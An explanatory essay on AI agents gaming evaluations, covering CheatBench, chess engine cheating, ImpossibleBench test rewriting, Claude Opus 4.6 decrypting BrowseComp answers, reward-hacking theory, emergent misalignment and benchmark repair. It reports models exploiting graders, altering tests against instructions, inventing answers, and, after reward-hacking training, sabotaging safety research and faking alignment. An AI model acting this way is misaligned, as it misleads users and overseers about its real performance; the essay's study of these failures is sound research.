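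In CheatBench, the cheating rate was 74.6 percent in runs where the agent voiced a suspicion that someone was testing its honesty, and 62.3 percent in the others. The difference doesn't show that suspicion encourages cheating, because an agent that has found a planted clue has more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat.

### One sentence in a chess test

Some of the first well-known examples of language models cheating came from chess. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to beat a chess engine that plays far better than they do. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 often exploited the test setup to win. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

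In 2026 Goodhart Labs ran a similar test in which the agent could secretly ask an engine for moves. The prompt included a sentence about measuring the agent's "ability to beat current best-in-class chess algorithms". Phan and colleagues repeated the test and changed that sentence to one about measuring the agent's "chess ability with other players". They left everything else the same, including the opponent, and ran 20 games with each version.

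| Model | Cheated with the original sentence | Cheated with the new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 20 games | 3 of 20 games |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 of 20 games | 0 of 20 games |

The new sentence did not forbid using an engine or mention honesty. Phan and colleagues think the original sentence confused the agents by setting an obviously impossible task, since no language model can beat the best engines on its own. The new sentence may also have made using an engine look more like cheating. Someone asked to beat an algorithm might reasonably use another algorithm, whereas using one against "other players" is a familiar way to cheat. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but in either case most of Astra's cheating depended on a detail of the wording.

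The three remaining games still count against Astra. Both versions said that the test evaluated its ability to play chess, and asking an engine for moves does not show that ability.

### When the tests contradict the task

ImpossibleBench has a similar weakness. Its tests contradict the written task, so Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating, but models pass in quite different ways. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 altered a faulty test despite an explicit instruction not to change the tests, but it left a comment explaining why the original expectation was wrong, so the user could see what it had done and why. In other cases, models wrote code whose only purpose was to satisfy contradictory requirements.

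Phan and colleagues call the first kind of response a "disclosed repair" and think evaluators should distinguish it from cheating. The distinction seems right for judging honesty, but a model that rewrites tests against instructions is still a problem for its user.

Some cases are ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.1 once kept a program's outdated behaviour, which the altered test required, and said this would preserve compatibility with older software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the explanation was an excuse or a misunderstanding. A second model, which was checking for cheating, accepted it.

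The setup also pressured models to keep going. The prompt told them to stop if they found a flawed test, but the program running the evaluation required a fixed number of turns and reported each failed attempt. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. The option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 had kept cheating under a strict prompt, but much of that cheating seems to have come from having no effective way to stop.

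Giving models a way out also helped in a different kind of task. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a set of small jobs, including one with an empty instruction file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 identified that the grader checked only the format of its answers, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. When the researchers told models to skip any job they could not do, the rate of such inventions fell to 7 percent for Grok and below 3 percent for every other model.

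They also tested seven other situations, such as a salesperson who is short of a quota. All the leading models exploited at least some of them. The researchers accept that some tasks may have been unclear, but in most settings at least one model had a low rate of exploitation. If that model could work out what the user wanted, unclear instructions are a weaker explanation for the other models' behaviour.

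The early chess results and ImpossibleBench's totals are therefore weak evidence of how often models knowingly cheat on a fair test. They do show that models under pressure often choose to pass instead of honestly reporting failure. METR's findings about o3 are stronger evidence, because METR had checked its instructions with people, and o3 kept planning to cheat when METR reworded them.

### Different tests, different cheating rates

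A cheating rate can mislead in the same ways as any other score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target. Astra did so in none of the cases, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent. Astra's 47 percent on CheatBench is consistent with this, since an agent can read a rival's work without attacking a system outside its task. But a company that saw only one of Astra's two results would misjudge how far it could trust the model.

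Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests agents in 25 other scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8 percent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. These rates are all lower than on CheatBench, but Opus 5.5 again cheated far less than the other two, so the gap is less likely to come from the peculiarities of one benchmark. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that they stay out of training data, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the instructions were fair.

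### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answers

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained answers to BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests how well models find obscure information on the web, although no one had planted a clue. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that in two of 1,266 tasks, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and got access to the protected answers. In one case, it had first used about 30 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on ordinary searches. It tried the same approach in 16 other tasks but failed for technical reasons.

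Anthropic later identified 11 answers that a version with several cooperating agents had reached by unintended routes. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those tasks, the model still got eight right, and the overall score fell only slightly, from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

Anthropic does not consider this an alignment failure, in which a model acts against what its developers or users want. It had asked the model to find the answers and had not restricted how it searched. A user with a real question would usually be happy to get the answer from any public source. However, Anthropic worries about how far a model might go to complete a difficult task, and says that developers need to keep defending their benchmarks as models find new ways around them.

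The case against Anthropic's view is that the model had recognised the task as a test. The benchmark's creators had protected the answers, so they clearly did not want test-takers to read them. An agent should be able to infer this without an explicit ban, according to CheatBench's first rule. A student who opened a locked answer book during an exam could not reasonably object that the instructions never mentioned it. *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, describes the episode as misuse that undermines the integrity of AI testing.

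The objection is strongest for one of the two successful runs, in which the model submitted the answer it had found without checking it. In the other run, the model confirmed the answer with an ordinary web search, which at least gave a user some independent support. In both runs, the model had enough information to suspect that the shortcut would defeat the purpose of the test, so the lack of a restriction is only a partial excuse.

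Anthropic could test its explanation by repeating the tasks with a plain instruction not to look for the benchmark's answers. If Opus 4.6 complied, the case would resemble the airline agent's loopholes, where the instructions were mostly to blame. If it still looked for the answers, the case would be more like o3's.

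## Repairing the model, the measure or both

After Claude Opus 4.6 obtained BrowseComp's protected answers, Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the affected tasks. This repaired the measure without changing the model. Training the model not to open protected answers would have repaired the model but not the measure.

### The case for repairing the measure first

If developers train a model to do well on a bad measure, it gets better at the wrong thing. More accurate forecasts of medical spending would not have made the health-risk score better at identifying sick people who spend little. An essay-scoring company could bring its software's scores closer to human marks by factoring in word count, but the software would be no better at judging writing.

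Repairing the measure also closes the loophole for every later model, whereas a prompt that keeps one model away from the loophole leaves it open to others. Many institutions can't repair the model. A university can't change how OpenAI trains ChatGPT, but it can move an exam into a supervised room.

The best argument for repairing the measure first is that developers need a sound measure to find out whether a repair to the model has succeeded. Without one, they may reward a model that has only become better at hiding what it does.

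### The case for repairing the model

No measure covers everything an institution cares about. Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, partly for faults the tests were not designed to catch. Outside benchmarks, there is often no test. Someone who asks an agent to clear out old files relies on it to work out which ones they would want to keep. More capable models also find more loopholes than a designer can list in advance, so they need to follow what the designer intended as well as the wording.

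Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a mathematical version of this argument in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy reward in place of the true one. They call a proxy *hackable* if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

One example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. Leaving out the kitchen does no harm because it is worth no more than either rewarded room.

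That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. One that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. If a system can follow any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or score them all the same. This holds even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. The main exception is a finite set of policies, such as all those that never act at random. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, though a designer still has to find it.

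The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current ones. The definition is also very strict. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if a robot could do more good by solving climate change instead, although no robot is likely to discover this while learning to wash dishes. Laidlaw and colleagues call the requirement clearly too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues accept that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice.

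Repairing a measure can therefore still be worthwhile despite the theorem, because a repair can turn a loophole that any model would find into one that hardly any would. But designers can't expect to make a measure safe under unlimited optimisation. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting what a system can do or how hard it optimises, and checking a trained system before using it.

Repairing the model runs into the same difficulty. To train a model to follow intentions, developers have to reward it for appearing to follow them, and that reward is another proxy.

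### How a flawed reward spreads other misbehaviour

The two faults can make each other worse. If an automated grader accepts a trick during training, the model learns to use it more often. The model's scores then rise, which gives its developers less reason to examine the grader. On a public benchmark with the same loophole, the model may also outscore a rival that exploits it less. Early checks can be falsely reassuring. In some experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed.

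In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that training models on programming tasks they could pass by cheating can lead to misbehaviour well beyond tests. Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs* that these models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and faked agreement with their training. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others.

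The most reliable remedy Anthropic tested, called *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to exploit them, but it did not go on to misbehave more widely.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, and 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. They then tested the trained models for other misbehaviour. In one scenario a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

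| How they trained the model | Did it exploit the tests? | Did it misbehave elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable tests, no permission | Yes | Yes |
| Exploitable tests, with permission in the prompt | Yes | About as little as models that never learned to exploit tests |
| Documents approving of exploits, then exploitable tests | Yes | Yes, more than without the documents |
| Tests with the loopholes closed | No | Little |

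The result in the third row was surprising. Jose and Stastny had first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. Afterwards, the model's answers were favourable to reward hacking, even when challenged, but training on the exploitable tests still made it misbehave. Its answers about reward hacking were therefore a poor predictor of how the later training would affect it.

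The evidence for giving permission is mixed. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute ran their own version of Anthropic's experiment and found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny's positive result comes from one model and one set of tasks. Anthropic has also reported that longer training sometimes made the method less effective.

Permission may also hide misbehaviour instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way gave acceptable answers to ordinary questions but misbehaved when given a prompt that resembled the one used in training, even one with the opposite meaning. The researchers trained their models to imitate examples, whereas Anthropic rewarded successful attempts. The effect was weaker but still present when the models learned from their own outputs or when the examples included reasoning.

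Researchers found the same problem when they diluted bad training data with good data. In one experiment, a fifth of GPT-4.1's training examples contained insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions no more than about 2 percent of the time, but 31 percent of the time when a prompt asked for the answer in a programming format. It would have passed a safety test made up only of ordinary questions, so a flawed measure can create a fault in a model that a second flawed measure fails to detect.

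### What this implies about blame

The tests and exploits in these experiments were the same with and without permission, so exploiting a test was not enough to cause the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny think models learn to associate reward hacking with other bad conduct from the text they are first trained on, so rewarding the hacking also strengthens the other conduct. Permission seems to weaken that association by making the exploit part of the task.

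If so, developers who reward a forbidden trick bear much of the blame for what the model does later. But by then the fault is in the model, and a company that uses the model will have a real problem with its behaviour, whoever caused it. Repairing the tests after training won't remove what the model has already learned, so the institution that caused a fault may not be the one that can repair it.

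Permitting the exploits can limit the wider damage, but the model still learns to exploit tests. Among the methods in the table, only repairing the tests to close their loopholes prevented both problems.

### Evidence on repairing benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which Branford and Kraft cite, gives an idea of how much repair is needed. In it, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found contested definitions and missing evidence of validity, and only 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

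Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist for benchmark creators. They ask creators to define what they are measuring, keep unrelated skills out of the score, choose representative questions, explain the limits of any reused material, check for contamination, report uncertainty, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. For example, an exam designed to be taken without a calculator uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it may not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

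A checklist takes little effort to use and could catch many faults early. The review shows what benchmark papers leave out, but it doesn't show that benchmarks that follow the checklist are better. It also excluded benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, some of them influential.

For benchmarks already in use, statistics can help find bad questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that is legitimate, the chance that model i answers question j correctly should follow

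P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. Better models should then be more likely to get any given question right. If good models tend to fail a question that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong, so the method flags the question for an expert to check.

Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a benchmark that expected "$5" and marked "5 dollars" wrong. The researchers flagged suspect questions in nine benchmarks, and in the benchmark where this worked best, 84 percent of the flagged questions had clear flaws. Such flaws can matter a lot when models' scores are close. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correcting the invalid questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

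The method misses some bad questions. If every model fails a question, for instance, the results can't show whether it is broken or just hard. It may also flag good questions on a benchmark that tests several unrelated abilities, since a model can be strong in one and weak in another. Truong and colleagues therefore use it to decide which questions experts should read first, not which to delete.

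*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that searches for ways to cheat on benchmarks. It directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark works, list its weaknesses and try to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular agent benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

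Wang and colleagues then had a second agent patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones when it was run again. The patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. The researchers repeated the cycle of attack and repair on those four, and within three rounds the share fell from near 100 percent to under 10 percent. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

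Patches could not fix the other benchmarks. In some, the agent worked in the same computer environment as the program that graded it and could interfere with the result. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still easy to exploit after patching. Their owners would have to redesign them so that the agent can't reach the grader.

A rate of zero means that BenchJack found no more exploits, but a stronger model might still find some. The high rates before patching don't show how often models cheat in ordinary use, because BenchJack was looking for exploits. A benchmark can also be secure but still invalid. SWE-Bench Pro was one of the four successes, but closing its loopholes would not have corrected the tests that reject good code.

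### Evidence on instructing models

Writing instructions takes much less work than redesigning a benchmark, and it sometimes works well. A clearer policy stopped the airline agent from using loopholes, and the instruction "Don't cheat!" nearly ended GPT-6 Astra's cheating on CheatBench. Other experiments have had weaker results.

In *BAITBENCH*, agents had to build programs that predict a number or a category from a table of data. In one task, many rows came from the same source, such as one user. An agent could look up that user's past results instead of learning a general pattern. This gave good scores on the public test, which contained the same users, but not on a hidden test with new ones.

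Under the basic instructions, the agents' stated goal was simply to get the best score on the public test. Looking up past results was arguably a reasonable way to do that, so the 60 percent rate under these instructions may overstate deliberate cheating. The second set of instructions is a fairer test because it included a warning against this kind of overlap, and the rate was still 54 percent.

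Individual models differed widely from that average. The warning reduced GPT-5.4's rate from 62 to 38 percent, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51 to 59 percent. The researchers also asked some agents to judge whether each experiment was valid and justify their answer before submitting. Reward hacking occurred in 56 percent of runs both with and without this step, but the comparison included only 71 runs with it and 63 without, so it could have missed an effect of ten points or more.

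Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid solutions and exploitable bugs in three puzzle games and tested five models. Forbidding exploits made them less common but did not eliminate them, and the models used more exploits on harder puzzles. In a separate test, three models played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. Once a model had used the hidden solution, it almost always did so again. An evaluator could therefore try setting achievable tasks and clearing the model's memory before each one, as well as changing the instructions.

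A company should test an instruction on the model it uses, since the same warning can help with one model and have no effect on another. The hidden test in BAITBENCH was more dependable than such warnings, because the shortcut gained the agent nothing on that test, whatever the agent intended.

### Who pays and who can make the repair

Some repairs to a measure take very little work. NIST reports that when Scale AI blocked models from a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15 percent. Other repairs take continual work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a developer that checked its training tasks before training a model but still made 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during training. Some tasks revealed the answer, and others had no instructions.

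That developer had good reason to pay, since the faults would have damaged its own model. The owner of a public benchmark has less reason, because most of the benefit goes to others. Stanford HAI reports that many benchmark organisations agree that measurement needs to improve but are reluctant to commit to continual upkeep.

AI companies have the money to repair benchmarks, but San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, point out that a company has little incentive to retire one that makes its models look good. Company funding can also create a conflict of interest. Branford and Kraft describe how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and the benchmark's creator, Epoch AI, kept the arrangement secret until o3's release. Shared funding through a public body or an industry group would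 reduce this problem, especially if the funders could not see the questions.

Only a developer can retrain a closed model such as ChatGPT. Its customers can change the instructions, restrict the agent's access or choose another model. Schools and employers, however, can change their own measures without anyone's permission, but they have to find the staff time for oral exams or structured interviews.

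If nobody funds a repair, the harm falls on the people the measure misjudges, such as patients who miss out on extra care and applicants who never get an interview. They usually can't make the repair themselves, and may not know that a faulty score affected them. This is a good reason to make whoever relies on a score for serious decisions responsible for checking it.

### Using a measure while it is known to be bad

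An institution often can't stop using a measure as soon as it discovers a fault. A university still has to award degrees, and an employer with hundreds of applicants still has to choose among them.

San Joaquin and colleagues propose a procedure for benchmarks that other institutions could adapt. A benchmark's owner first decides whether to retire all of it or only part. For example, one analysis of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions it examined, but in only about 6.5 percent of questions overall. That would justify dropping or rewriting the virology section and keeping the rest. If a measure's basic assumption has failed, the whole measure needs to be retired.

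The owner then publishes the reasons, a timetable, a replacement if there is one, and advice on how to read past scores. It numbers each version so that nobody compares scores from the old test with scores from the new one. It also tells the main users directly and lets people appeal. If a benchmark's creators have abandoned it, a government body or an industry panel can do this instead. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest the European Union's AI Office for benchmarks of dangerous abilities. This is a proposal, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

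In the meantime, the institution should give the measure less weight. If its correlation with the target has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1, people who score two standard deviations above average on the measure will, on average, be only about 0.2 standard deviations above average on the target, compared with 1.2 before. That difference is too small to justify rejecting anyone, so the institution should rely more on other evidence, provided it has checked that evidence too.

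How an institution can use a flawed measure also depends on the harm a mistake would cause. A university can keep using take-home essays for practice and feedback after they have stopped being safe for deciding degrees. A website can keep using a biased toxicity filter to choose which posts a moderator reads first, but should not let it delete posts. The institution can also recheck a random sample of past decisions and reopen cases where an error did serious damage, such as excluding a patient from a care programme.

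Developers should also stop training models on a measure they know is exploitable, even if they keep reporting its scores. Withdrawing a misleading score is much easier than removing behaviour that a model has learned from it.
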